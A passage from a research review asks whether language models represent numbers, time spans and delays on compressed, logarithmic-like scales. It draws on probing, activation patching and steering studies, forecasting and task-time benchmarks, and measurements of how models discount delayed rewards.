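Distances between numbers fit the logarithmic scale best at layers 23 and 22. In Llama, the size direction was about four times as effective as a random direction at layer 5, where the fit is weaker, but barely more effective than a random one at layer 23. Cacioli concludes that the model does not use the layers where the fit is best to compare numbers.

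The paper gives the effect at Llama's layer 23 as 0.001 in its results table and 0.011 in its discussion, where random directions score 0.009. The ratio is 1.22 either way. If the effect is 0.001, the layer hardly responds to a push. If it is 0.011, the layer responds over a third as much as layer 5 does, but to a push in almost any direction. The contrast between layers is much weaker in Mistral, where the ratio only falls from 2.85 to 2.29.

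Cacioli gives two caveats. The probe had far more weights than numbers to fit, so many other directions would have fitted equally well, and Cacioli didn't test several of them. The experiment also pushed along a single straight line, so it could miss a late layer that reads size from a curve or from several directions together. A further problem is that the direction came from numbers written as digits, while many of the quantities in the prompts were in words, so the push may have been poorly aimed at every layer.

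Timing could explain the weak effect in late layers, whatever scale the model uses. Zhu and colleagues patched activations in Mistral-7B as it solved addition problems. Before layer 14, patching the number tokens had a large effect on the sum, while patching the last token of the prompt had little. After layer 20, the reverse was true. By then the model has apparently moved the information needed for the sum from the number tokens to the last token, where it produces the answer. If Cacioli shifted the activations of the number tokens, layers 22 and 23 were probably too late to have much effect.

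Even the effect at layer 5 isn't specific to a logarithmic scale, because a direction along which numbers increase will tend to affect comparisons however the numbers are spaced. Cacioli did not compare the layer 5 direction with one trained on the plain values or on the number of digits.

### Comparing lengths in different units

The closest thing to evidence that a model uses a logarithmic variable comes from *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, published in June 2026. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests how Qwen3-4B-Base compares metric lengths. To compare 300 centimetres with 2 metres, a model could add two terms:

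log₁₀(300 / 2) + log₁₀(1 cm / 1 m) = 2.18 − 2 = 0.18

The sum is positive, so the first length is greater. The first term depends only on the numbers and the second only on the units.

The researchers searched the activations for one set of directions that carries the first term and another that carries the second. They then altered the activations along these directions and checked whether the model's answer changed as the sum predicts. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, where the two-term account predicted the model's answers better than three alternatives did at every reported layer. One alternative used the logarithm of each whole length, another used the numbers and units as written, and the third combined the first term with the identities of the units.

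The result supports Cacioli's finding that models do not place "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" together. Qwen seems to weigh the difference in numbers against the difference in units. If it first converted each length to a position on one shared scale, the account based on whole lengths should have done best, but it did not.

This result is weaker evidence that the model computes logarithms, because none of the three alternatives used the plain difference between the numbers. Metric units also differ by factors of ten, so a model could get most pairs right by comparing how many digits the numbers have with how many powers of ten separate the units. On lengths like these, that rule would be hard to distinguish from a difference in logarithms. Minutes, hours and days would be a better test because the factors between them are 60 and 24.

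*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) also uses interventions to study how Qwen compares numbers. It concludes that Qwen relies on linear representations of numbers, even though curved, helix-like ones are also present. "Linear" here, as in the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper, doesn't mean evenly spaced, so this isn't evidence against a compressed scale.

### Adding numbers digit by digit

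Results on addition are clearer, and they are evidence against models using an overall magnitude. Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for the sum of 5678 and 1234 and replaced activations at layer 8 with those from a prompt in which the first number was 9999. Mistral reads numbers one digit at a time, so they could replace the activations for each digit separately.

| Patched digit | Model's answer | Equivalent sum |
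|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| First | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| Second | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| Third | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| Fourth | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |
| All four | 11233 | 9999 + 1234 |

The second-to-last row matters most. A probe can read the whole number, 9999, from the activation at its final digit. If the model used that magnitude, patching in that activation should have moved the answer well towards 11,233. Instead, the answer rose by 1, as though only the final digit had changed. Probes can also read a number's value at every later token of the prompt, but patching the tokens that aren't part of a number had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues describe the value at those tokens as memorised but not used.

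The table covers only one sum, and a logarithmic scale would be awkward for addition. Still, the probe reads the value accurately from an activation that supplies only one digit to the calculation, so a probe's success is little evidence that the model uses what the probe finds.

Steering along a size direction did change the answer when Zhu and colleagues applied it while the model was writing the sum. They trained a probe to predict the base-2 logarithm of the model's own answer and added the probe's direction to the activations at each new token. Pushing layers 14 to 19 made the answer larger in 73 per cent of 1,000 problems, far more often than their baselines did. For example, the answer to 2,936 + 3,519 rose from 6,455 to 12,515. The same push produced gibberish when applied to layers 0 to 5 and had no effect when applied to layers 25 to 30.

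This shows that the model's answer depends on something that correlates with the answer's size. That could be a magnitude, the first digit or the number of digits, and in the example the answer gained a digit. Because the researchers counted any larger answer as a success, the 73 per cent doesn't depend on the shape of the scale either. The size of the changes would be more informative. If the model uses a logarithm, a push of fixed strength should multiply small and large sums by about the same factor. The push nearly doubled 6,455, so it should also nearly double 2,500 and 15,000 if the scale is logarithmic.

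### A count that models do use

Counting gives better evidence that a model relies on a representation that gets less precise for larger quantities. Much training text, such as old emails and source code, has lines of limited width. To continue such text, a model has to track how many characters the current line holds, work out the width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word fits. Tokens vary in length and the text doesn't state the count, so the model has to estimate it. In this respect, the task is more like estimating the number of dots in a cloud than reading a numeral.

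In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found ten features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that each respond to a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, which the researchers compare to the way biological number codes broaden. Together the features trace a twisting curve that lies mostly within six dimensions.

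Two interventions show that the model uses this curve. Deleting the six dimensions at one early layer made predictions much worse where the text had a line break, but barely affected other predictions. In a line with 42 characters, replacing just these six dimensions of the activation with their average values for other character counts was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting the three main dimensions at layer 5 made line breaks much less accurate at every width they tested, while deleting three random dimensions had almost no effect. Llama's breaks missed the right width by 13.5 characters on average, and by more when lines were long.

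This is the best argument that models use their compressed representations. But neither study shows that the scale is logarithmic, and some results suggest that the compression is mild. Gurnee and colleagues compared the curve in Haiku with a set of waves that doesn't account for the widening. The waves explained at most 10 per cent less of the variation than the same number of principal components. In Llama, an ideal helix with evenly spaced counts explained 69 per cent of the variation across individual tokens.

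The widening may also result from how the model counts. Haiku's first layer estimates the character count roughly as the number of tokens times an average length of about four characters, with a correction for long and short tokens. Each token adds some error. If those errors are independent, a line four times as long will have twice the error, whereas a logarithmic scale with constant noise would give it four times the error. Comparing the widths of the ten ranges would help distinguish the two explanations.

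Todd and colleagues point out that long lines are rarer in training text. The model may therefore make larger errors on long lines because it has seen fewer examples of them in training, rather than because its code for high counts is coarser. The interventions show that the model needs its count, but they don't isolate the effect of the coarser code, so they don't show that it causes the model's mistakes.

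### When a probe knows the answer and the model doesn't

A probe of a model's activations can be much more accurate than the model's own answers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tested seven open models on comparisons between numbers in different notations, such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" A linear classifier applied to the activation at the end of the question picked the larger number 93.5 to 98.9 per cent of the time, while the models' own answers were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number, whatever its size.

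The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on many examples, while the models saw only one worked example in the prompt. All the models correctly compare two numbers written in the same notation. Ordinary finetuning on the task raised their average accuracy from 57.3 to 91.6 per cent, so most of their gap with the classifier came from failing to use information they already had.

The researchers then tested whether a better internal comparison leads to better answers. During finetuning, they trained the model and the classifier together, minimising

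L = L_answer + 0.02 · L_classifier

where the first term penalises wrong answers and the second penalises activations from which the classifier cannot tell the larger number. Average accuracy rose further, to 94.8 per cent. Half of this extra gain came from one model, a Qwen-based version of DeepSeek-R1, which went from 84.1 to 95.2 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse.

The researchers conclude that better internal knowledge causes better answers. But the experiment does not support a logarithmic scale, because the classifier only has to predict which number is larger. They also tried adding the loss of the probe that predicts each number's logarithm, but this brought no improvement. If the models compared numbers by their positions on a logarithmic scale, sharpening those positions should have helped.

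Even the narrower conclusion goes beyond the evidence, as experiments by Todd and colleagues illustrate. They trained Llama-3.1-8B only to make an internal representation match an ideal shape, without rewarding correct outputs. For the line-breaking task they used an evenly spaced helix, and the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. For questions such as "What month is four months after June?", they used a set of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, and accuracy rose from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent.

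They then copied just the improved representation back into the original model. If the neater shape had caused the gains, this should have reproduced them. But the line-breaking error only fell to 12.9 characters, and accuracy on months only reached 37.3 per cent. Training had evidently changed other things that mattered more. The same could be true of the number comparisons, where the extra loss also altered every layer before the one the classifier read. The paper on those comparisons acknowledges that its experiments did not intervene on the representations while the models were answering.

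### Reading and changing time horizons

Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that determine whether it chooses a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. They patched individual components between prompts, used gradients to estimate the effects of many more, and trained probes at each layer. All three methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, which is a wide range for a model with 36 layers. The attention step at layer 24 stood out. The region isn't specific to time, since at most of the same layers a probe could also predict how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far, with over 95 per cent accuracy.

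The researchers then steered the model with a direction from a probe that separates short-term from long-term text. The largest effect was in layer 22, where their score for long-term answers rose from 0.17 to 1.39, which they convert to a 3.4-fold increase in the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one. If the score is a log-odds, as this conversion implies, the probability of a long-term answer rose from about 54 to 80 per cent. Just above the strength used here, the quality of the text declined. Steering in the opposite direction made open-ended answers focus on immediate triage.

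Steering worked best in layers 19 to 22, but the most accurate probe was at layer 26, where steering had little effect. This may be because the attention step at layer 24 seems to play a large part in determining the preference, and steering at layer 26 comes after that step. The preference may be easiest to read at layer 26 because the model has mostly computed it by then. A similar delay could explain why Cacioli found the clearest number scale in layers where steering had little effect.

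Gupta and Shenk compared two kinds of patch in seven models. One replaced the whole activation from a short-horizon prompt with that from a long-horizon prompt. The other replaced only the part along the direction d that joins the average short prompt to the average long one:

h_patched = h_short + (h_long · d − h_short · d) d

The ratio of the two effects shows how much of the influence this one direction carries. In Pythia-12B and Gemma2-2B the ratio fell steadily from early layers to late ones, but the other models showed no consistent trend. In Llama-3.1-8B the single direction had practically no effect at any layer. The measured change in the model's predictions was around a hundred-millionth, compared with a thousandth to a tenth in the other models. Gupta and Shenk don't know whether this reflects how Llama works or a fault in the run. If the result is real, it is a problem for the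 logarithmic account, because Llama had one of the best logarithmic fits of the seven models, along a similar direction.

In their comparison of attention heads, almost none ranked in the top ten both for encoding the horizon and for affecting the output, but the heads that affect the output probably do encode the horizon. Two unrelated top-ten lists would share half a head on average in the smallest model (208 heads) and far less in the largest (1,600 heads). The lack of overlap therefore means that the rankings are nearly unrelated, not opposed. Across all heads, the correlations between the two rankings were weakly positive, from 0.04 to 0.31. Probes could also read the horizon from the typical head with 93 to 98 per cent accuracy, so a head outside the top ten may carry the information almost as well as one inside it. In Pythia, the two groups of heads overlapped substantially when the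 researchers used a looser threshold for counting a head as important.

Gupta and Shenk also asked whether steering should follow a straight line from short to long horizons or the curve they fitted through all ten. In 9 of 14 combinations of model and prompt type, the two paths led to equally natural predictions. They recommend the straight line, but they didn't test whether either path changes a model's plans as intended.

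These experiments on time all treat the horizon as either short or long, so they can't show whether a model's decisions follow a logarithmic scale. Rios-Sialer and colleagues' investment prompts could, because they state specific horizons. A researcher could find the push that makes a model choose as if a one-year horizon were five years, then apply it to prompts with a ten-year horizon. If the model then chose as it does at fifty years, its decisions would depend on ratios of time. If it chose as it does at fourteen, they would depend on differences.

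## Forecasts of quantities and estimates of task time

If a compressed scale distorts a model's forecasts, their errors should show a recognisable pattern. Large errors alone are not evidence of compression, because they can have many other causes.

### What errors compression would produce

If a model stores quantities on a logarithmic scale with constant noise and converts them back when it answers, its errors grow in proportion to the quantity, as in scalar variability. The relative error is the same for 10 as for 100,000. (A linear scale with constant noise would make relative errors shrink as quantities grow.)

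A model might also lean towards typical values when it is unsure. If σ is the noise and τ is the spread of true values, both in base-10 logarithms, the best estimate moves only part of the way from the typical value to the noisy reading. The fraction is

b = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

On a graph of log estimate against log truth, the estimates then follow a line with slope b below 1. The estimates are too high for small quantities and too low for large ones. An error that multiplies every quantity by the same factor shifts the line up or down but leaves the slope at 1, so it isn't compression.

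The table works through one example of each, with noise of 0.1, a typical value of 1,000 and a slope of 0.7.

| True value | Constant relative noise (two-thirds of estimates) | Pull towards 1,000 | Always three times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 to 12.6 | 40 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 790 to 1,260 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 79,000 to 126,000 | 25,000 | 300,000 |

Noise of 0.1 is too small to cause the pull in the third column. It gives a slope of 0.99 if most true values lie within a factor of ten of the typical one (τ = 1). A slope of 0.7 needs noise of 0.65, or typical errors of a factor of 4.5, and probes can read numbers from activations far more precisely than that. A slope well below 1 is therefore more likely to mean that a model lacks information about the answer than that it stores numbers imprecisely. The pull doesn't require a logarithmic scale either, since any sensible forecaster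 with poor information would show it.

A model could also fail to reverse the compression and treat a position on a power-law scale as if the scale were linear. The slope would then equal the exponent of the scale. With the exponent of 0.01 that Cacioli fitted to distances between numbers, multiplying the true value by a million would raise the estimate by only 15 per cent. No model's answers are nearly that flat, so models must undo most of whatever compression they have.

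### Prediction intervals for large and small quantities

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, collected 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the silver market's supply deficit for 2025. Eleven models could search about 320,000 articles before giving a range that should contain the answer 90 per cent of the time. None reached that target. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, with ranges that contained the answer 79.1 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5 per cent.

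Coverage fell as the answers got larger. It was above 80 per cent for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10. When the answer was above 100,000, coverage was below 65 per cent for most models and below 50 per cent for several.

Constant relative noise would not produce this decline. A range from 20 per cent below an estimate to 20 per cent above it would catch the truth equally often at every size. The benchmark's main score makes the same point, because it depends only on ratios:

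score = log(upper / lower) + 20 · log(miss)

where "miss" is the factor by which the truth lies outside the range, or 1 if it lies inside. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a range of 80 to 120 scores 0.4 if the answer is 100 and 4.9 if it is 150. Multiplying all these numbers by 1,000 changes nothing. Yet above 100,000 the average score was over 10 for most models, and 23.7 for Gemini 3 Pro.

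Compression stronger than a logarithm could explain part of this. If the steps between powers of ten shrink but the noise doesn't, relative error grows with the size of the number. AlQuabeh and colleagues reported scaling indices of 0.83 for Llama-2-7B and 0.54 for Pythia-2.8B, which would make relative error grow 1.2-fold and 1.9-fold with each power of ten. But those are small, older models, tested on repeating numbers from a prompt, and nobody has measured the scale inside the eleven forecasters.

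A simpler explanation is that questions with large answers may be harder, because they concern different subjects or quantities that sources rarely report. Coverage fell from about 86 per cent when models searched once to 65 per cent when they searched five times, which Qin and Andriushchenko attribute to the difficulty of the questions. They don't report the effect of answer size among questions that needed the same number of searches.

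Mistakes with units could also have a large effect on the average score. If a question asks for millions of ounces and a model answers in single ounces, the answer is wrong by a factor of a million, which adds 276 points to its score. If 5 per cent of the answers in a group had this error, the group's average would rise by about 14. Confusing 5 per cent with 0.05 would similarly worsen scores on small quantities. Several models did also score worse on answers between 0 and 1, and there is no reason to expect that from a logarithmic scale.

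The width of the ranges also depends on the prompt. GPT-5.4's coverage dropped from 75.3 to 68.2 per cent when the instructions did not specify 90 per cent. At least some of the shortfall therefore comes from how wide a range the model gives, not from how precisely it can represent the quantity.

Asking the same questions in different units would separate the effect of a question's difficulty from the effect of the number's size. For example, a forecast of 4.76 million people could be requested in people, thousands or millions. If coverage stayed the same across units, the size of the written number would not explain why coverage differs between questions.

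### Quick estimates of unfamiliar quantities

Fermi problems ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 529 of these problems to 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The true answers ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰. The models had their thinking modes switched off and had to answer before giving their reasoning, so their answers were close to first guesses.

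All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. With the most extreme answers excluded, the slope of log estimate against log truth was between 0.52 and 0.79, and overestimates typically gave way to underestimates at about two million. Fortuna and Bertalanič call this a behavioural counterpart of the compression that AlQuabeh and colleagues and Cacioli found inside models.

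Their own figures suggest that it is mostly a result of poor information. The slopes and correlations they report imply that in 14 of the 15 models, the estimates varied more from question to question than the true answers did, whereas answers squeezed towards the middle should vary less. They also fitted the straight line that best converts a model's estimates into true values. Its slope would be above 1 if the estimates were too compressed, but it was below 1, so estimates closer to the middle would have been more accurate.

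Imprecise handling of large numbers doesn't seem to explain the errors either. When models listed the factors and a calculator multiplied them, errors grew by about half an order of magnitude, which Fortuna and Bertalanič attribute to badly chosen factors. Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. Their errors correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 after the trend with size was removed, as would be expected if the models had learned similar things from similar text.

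### Growth that speeds up

Forecasts of growth are a useful test because a model that compresses large numbers, and doesn't reverse the compression when it answers, should underestimate how large a growing quantity will become. People make this error. In experiments published in 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend an exponentially growing pollution index, and the answers were far too low.

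More capable language models tend to err in the other direction. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) generated 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public health measure brought them down. Models received 60 steps of the rise as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 steps ahead, giving five percentiles for each forecast. The rank correlation between models' scores on the whole distribution and an index of their general capability was −0.62, meaning that more capable models tended to forecast worse. When growth was linear and followed by a similar fall, the correlation was +0.61.

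The main cause was the upper end of the forecasts. More capable models projected stronger continued growth, which raised their 90th percentile but barely changed their 10th. The same reversal appeared in 1,339 measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962, where more capable models did better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

In one forecast of Brazilian hyperinflation, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. A model that compressed the differences between large numbers would be unlikely to make that mistake.

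However, a logarithmic scale could also produce overshooting in another way. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a model that extended straight lines on that scale would continue exponential growth and overshoot when the growth stopped. Such a model should also overshoot on linear growth. For example, a series that rises from 100 to 160 in 60 steps reaches 370 after another 210 steps if it keeps adding the same amount, but about 830 if it keeps growing by the same percentage. More capable models did better on linear series, so they can probably distinguish linear from exponential growth.

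The contrast with people may also partly reflect how the studies measured error. Wagenaar and Sagaria judged answers against growth that continued, while Merrill and colleagues used growth that ended. A forecaster who extended the curve perfectly would be accurate in the first study and too high in the second. Merrill and colleagues also scored errors in the units of the quantity, and this penalizes overshooting more than undershooting by the same factor. If the outcome is 100, a percentile ten times too high misses by 900 and one ten times too low misses by 90. Scoring the same forecasts on a logarithmic scale would show how much of the reversal depends on this choice of units.

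More capable models are better at some kinds of extrapolation. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of series that fluctuate around a stable average. Smaller models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, like people, expected deviations from the average to last longer than they did. Larger models from the same companies were closer to the correct forecast.

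### How long a model expects its own work to take

Time estimates offer a cleaner comparison, because researchers can measure how long a task takes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to predict how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising a text. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o, but only 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B and 0.55 times for OLMo3-7B. The paper's headline result, that models overestimate by a factor of 4 to 7, therefore applies only to the two OpenAI models.

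OLMo's estimates of task time had no correlation with the actual times. They were 1.8 times the actual time for easy tasks and 0.4 times for very hard ones. This pattern resembles compression, but any estimates unrelated to the actual times would also be too high for short tasks and too low for long ones.

Garikaparthi also asked four models which of two tasks would take longer, using 11 pairs in which the apparently harder task finished sooner. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 pairs, probably because it judged by difficulty. The other three models got 5 or 6 right, which is about chance. This evidence is weak even for GPT-5, because there were so few pairs and the times in some were as close as 8.3 and 8.4 seconds.

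A model cannot directly measure its own speed, which depends on the hardware and on how many other requests it is serving. The task times it can learn from text are mostly those of people. This would explain an overestimate by a roughly constant factor, even if the model does not represent durations on a compressed scale.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a larger study of newer models, supports that explanation. It asked three models, working as agents with their usual tools, to forecast their running time on 222 tasks. It then ran the tasks separately without a time limit and fitted the slope of log forecast against log running time.

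| Model | Slope (95 per cent interval) | Average forecast ÷ running time | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.89 (0.78 to 0.99) | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.89 (0.78 to 1.01) | About 3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.12 (0.97 to 1.29) | 1.4 | 2.9 |

A slope of 0.89 means that a task that takes 100 times longer gets a forecast about 60 times longer. That is mild compression at most, and Astra shows none. This figure may exaggerate the compression, because the researchers ran each task only once, and random variation in running time flattens the slope. Sol's main error is that it overestimates nearly every task's duration by a factor of about three.

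In an earlier trial by the same researchers, on a single benchmark of programming tasks, estimates did shift towards the middle of the range. Tasks within one benchmark resemble each other, so a model has less information on which to base its estimates.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told the agents to work for a set period, with three different periods for each task. When the period was 16 times longer, Fable worked only 1.9 times longer, a slope of 0.24, mostly because it stopped when it had finished the task. On open-ended work, where there was always more to do, its slope was 0.77. The low slope therefore has nothing to do with how the model represents time, although it resembles the well-known human tendency to overestimate short intervals and underestimate long ones.

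### Human task times and elapsed time

Models' estimates of how long tasks take people seem compressed. *BRIDGE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 put tasks in roughly the right order, but that their estimates were too high and covered too narrow a range. Anthropic had Claude estimate human task times to calculate how much time the model saves, and found promising accuracy on software tasks with recorded durations. Claude also tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*. A brief description leaves out much of what determines how long a person will take, so some compression is reasonable whatever scale the model uses.

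Judging elapsed time is a different skill from forecasting it. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models infer elapsed time from the amount of text. The researchers showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot answers, one much longer than the other, said that one model had written both at constant speed, and asked which had taken longer. Accuracy ranged from 67 to 92 per cent. The researchers also tested the models with token counts and false timestamps that made the longer answer look quicker, and told them to follow the timestamps. The two smallest models did so in only 13 and 16 per cent of cases, and the two reasoning models in 94 and 99 per cent.

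Wang and colleagues conclude that models have some awareness of time passing. However, the task only requires comparing two pieces of text, so a model could succeed by being aware of their lengths. The task also tests only whether models order durations correctly, not how they space them on a scale. Sorting the pairs by the ratio of their lengths would show whether accuracy depends on that ratio.

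A model that has finished a real task seems to rely heavily on written clues to estimate how long it worked. With the record of its session intact, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. After Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed timestamps and other clues from the record, the factor was 5.4.

### Whether anyone has linked forecast errors to the internal scale

No study seems to have measured both a model's internal scale and the errors in its forecasts. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite the work on internal compression but measure only the models' answers. Merrill and colleagues leave the internal causes of overshooting to a separate paper.

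The closest study, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), trained probes on the internal states of an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether its forecasts would turn out to be correct. The probes gave more realistic confidence levels than the model itself stated. The study didn't examine how the model spaced quantities, but one result bears on whether reasoning would correct a distorted scale. When the researchers forced a larger version of the model to answer before reasoning, it usually gave the same forecast it would have reached after reasoning, and reasoning improved accuracy only slightly. If this also holds for numerical forecasts, a distortion present before the model reasons could remain in its final forecast.

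Much of the data for a direct test already exists. The 15 models in the Fermi study are open, and they include versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose internal spacing AlQuabeh and colleagues measured. Measuring the spacing in the other 13 would show whether models with more compressed scales also have lower slopes. The comparison would have to account for gaps in each model's knowledge, since these also lower the slope.

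## Choices about delayed rewards and deadlines

Someone choosing between $100 today and $120 in three months must decide how much the delay reduces the later reward's value. Economists call this reduction discounting. If a model represents delays on a compressed scale and uses that scale to choose, its discounting should follow a curve of a particular shape. Several studies have measured discounting curves in language models, mostly with questions about money.

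### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same proportion of its value with every month of delay. An amount A that arrives after t months has a present value of

V = A · e^(−rt)

where r is the discount rate. Under hyperbolic discounting, the present value is

V = A / (1 + kt)

where a larger k means more impatience. Here the early months matter most. With k at 0.1 per month, the first month of delay removes 9 per cent of the reward's value, while going from month 100 to month 101 removes only 0.9 per cent of what is left.

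Hyperbolic discounting makes choices inconsistent over time. With the same k, $120 in three months is worth $92 today, so a person would take $100 now instead. If both payments are two years further off, the larger is worth $32 and the smaller $29, so the person plans to wait. Two years later, they take the $100 after all. People often reverse their choices this way. An exponential discounter never does, because each extra month of delay reduces both values by the same proportion.

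### How compressed time produces a hyperbola

In *Loss of self-control in intertemporal choice may be attributable to logarithmic time-perception*, Takahashi (2005) proposed that people might discount at a constant rate but perceive delays logarithmically. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Perceived delay is τ = a · ln(1 + bt). Adding 1 makes a delay of zero feel like zero.
2. The person discounts perceived delay exponentially, so V = A · e^(−ρτ), where ρ is a constant rate.
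3. Substituting the first formula into the second gives V = A · (1 + bt)^(−ρa).

If ρa equals 1, this is the hyperbola above, with k = b. For other values it is a generalised hyperbola, and the discount rate still falls as the delay grows. The constant b determines the delay at which compression becomes noticeable, because the scale is almost linear for delays much shorter than 1/b.

The table uses b = 0.1 per month and ρa = 1. The last column shows exponential discounting of real time, at a rate that gives the same value at ten months.

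| Delay | Perceived delay | Value of $100 | Average rate per month | Value of $100, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.10 | $91 | 9.5% | $93 |
| 10 months | 0.69 | $50 | 6.9% | $50 |
| 100 months | 2.40 | $9 | 2.4% | $0.10 |

The delay grows tenfold from the second row to the third, but the perceived delay grows only 3.5-fold, so the reward keeps far more of its value than under exponential discounting. Other compressed scales have a similar effect. If perceived delay grew with the square root of real delay, the three values would be $80, $50 and $11. A falling discount rate is therefore at best a sign of a compressed scale, which need not be logarithmic.

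*Discounting Time and Time Discounting* (Zauberman, Kim and colleagues, 2009) tested the idea on people. Participants rated how long future delays felt and made choices about delayed rewards. The ratings grew more slowly than the delays. Discount rates calculated from calendar time fell as the delay grew, but those calculated from each person's perceived time were roughly constant. This is good evidence for Takahashi's account because the study measured perceived time separately from the choices.

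### Discount curves in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. They fitted an exponential curve and a hyperbola to these estimates. The hyperbola closely matched GPT-4o's choices, while the exponential fitted poorly. Across models, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential worse as general capability rose.

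This result most resembles compressed time, but it has limits. The researchers left out models whose choices did not produce a consistent curve, so the trend describes only the rest. They compared just two curves, and anything that makes a model especially reluctant to accept a short delay would favour the hyperbola. Their method also assumes that a model values $2,000 twice as much as $1,000.

Mazeika and colleagues infer from the hyperbolic shape that larger models give considerable weight to the future. That doesn't follow from the shape alone, because the weight also depends on the discount rate. Under the hyperbola in the table above, $100 in five years is worth $14 today, while under an exponential curve at 0.5 per cent a month it is worth $74.

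Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, measured the rates themselves in 16 models. They asked each model to choose, for a user, between $100 now and a slightly larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. They raised the later amount in small steps and asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time. The annual interest rate that best matched a model's choices over all four delays ranged from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

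Exponential discounting predicts the same discount rate at every delay, while compressed time predicts a rate that falls steadily as the delay grows. The table gives the rates for five of the models. The last two rows are calculations that match Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rates at one month and five years.

| | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
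| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| *Logarithmic time* | *24.8%* | *20.8%* | *17.7%* | *9.0%* |
| *Flat premium of 1.3%, plus 8.7% a year* | *24.8%* | *11.4%* | *10.1%* | *9.0%* |

Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate fell at every step. In 12 of the 16 models, the rate was higher at five years than at one year, the opposite of what compressed time predicts. Nine models had their highest rate at one month, and Fish and colleagues suggest that these models may be accounting for the inconvenience of having to wait at all. The last row supports this for Gemini, whose rates fit a flat premium for any delay plus a constant interest rate better than they fit logarithmic time. GPT-4o's rates also drop sharply after one month and then level off, so a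 flat premium might explain some of the hyperbolic shape that Mazeika and colleagues found in that model.

These data don't exclude every hyperbola. On a standard hyperbola, a discount rate that starts at 5.4 per cent a year falls only to 4.8 per cent at five years, which is close to GPT-5's result. But compression on that curve would begin only at delays of nearly 20 years, so the scale would be almost linear over the range tested.

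Fish and colleagues also told 15 of the models which interest rate the user wanted them to apply. The models then chose correctly 94 to 100 per cent of the time, even though the amounts were close to the break-even point. Large models can evidently calculate how much a delay reduces a payment's value, so a compressed internal scale need not determine their choices.

### Patience depends on the questions

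Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave four models a standard set of 27 choices between a small reward today and a larger one later. The usual scoring assumes that discounting is hyperbolic and estimates the discount rate, k, per day, so it measures how steep the discounting is but can't test whether the curve is a hyperbola. A human comparison group scored about 0.013. Qwen3-4B scored 0.0025, while Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model all scored 0.0016. At the human rate, $50 today is worth as much as $115 in 100 days, compared with $58 at a rate of 0.0016.

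The researchers summarise the models' discounting as three to eight times less steep than people's. The figure of three comes from a test in which they told Qwen3-4B to answer as a heroin user. Without that instruction, the models' discount rates were five to eight times lower than the human rate.

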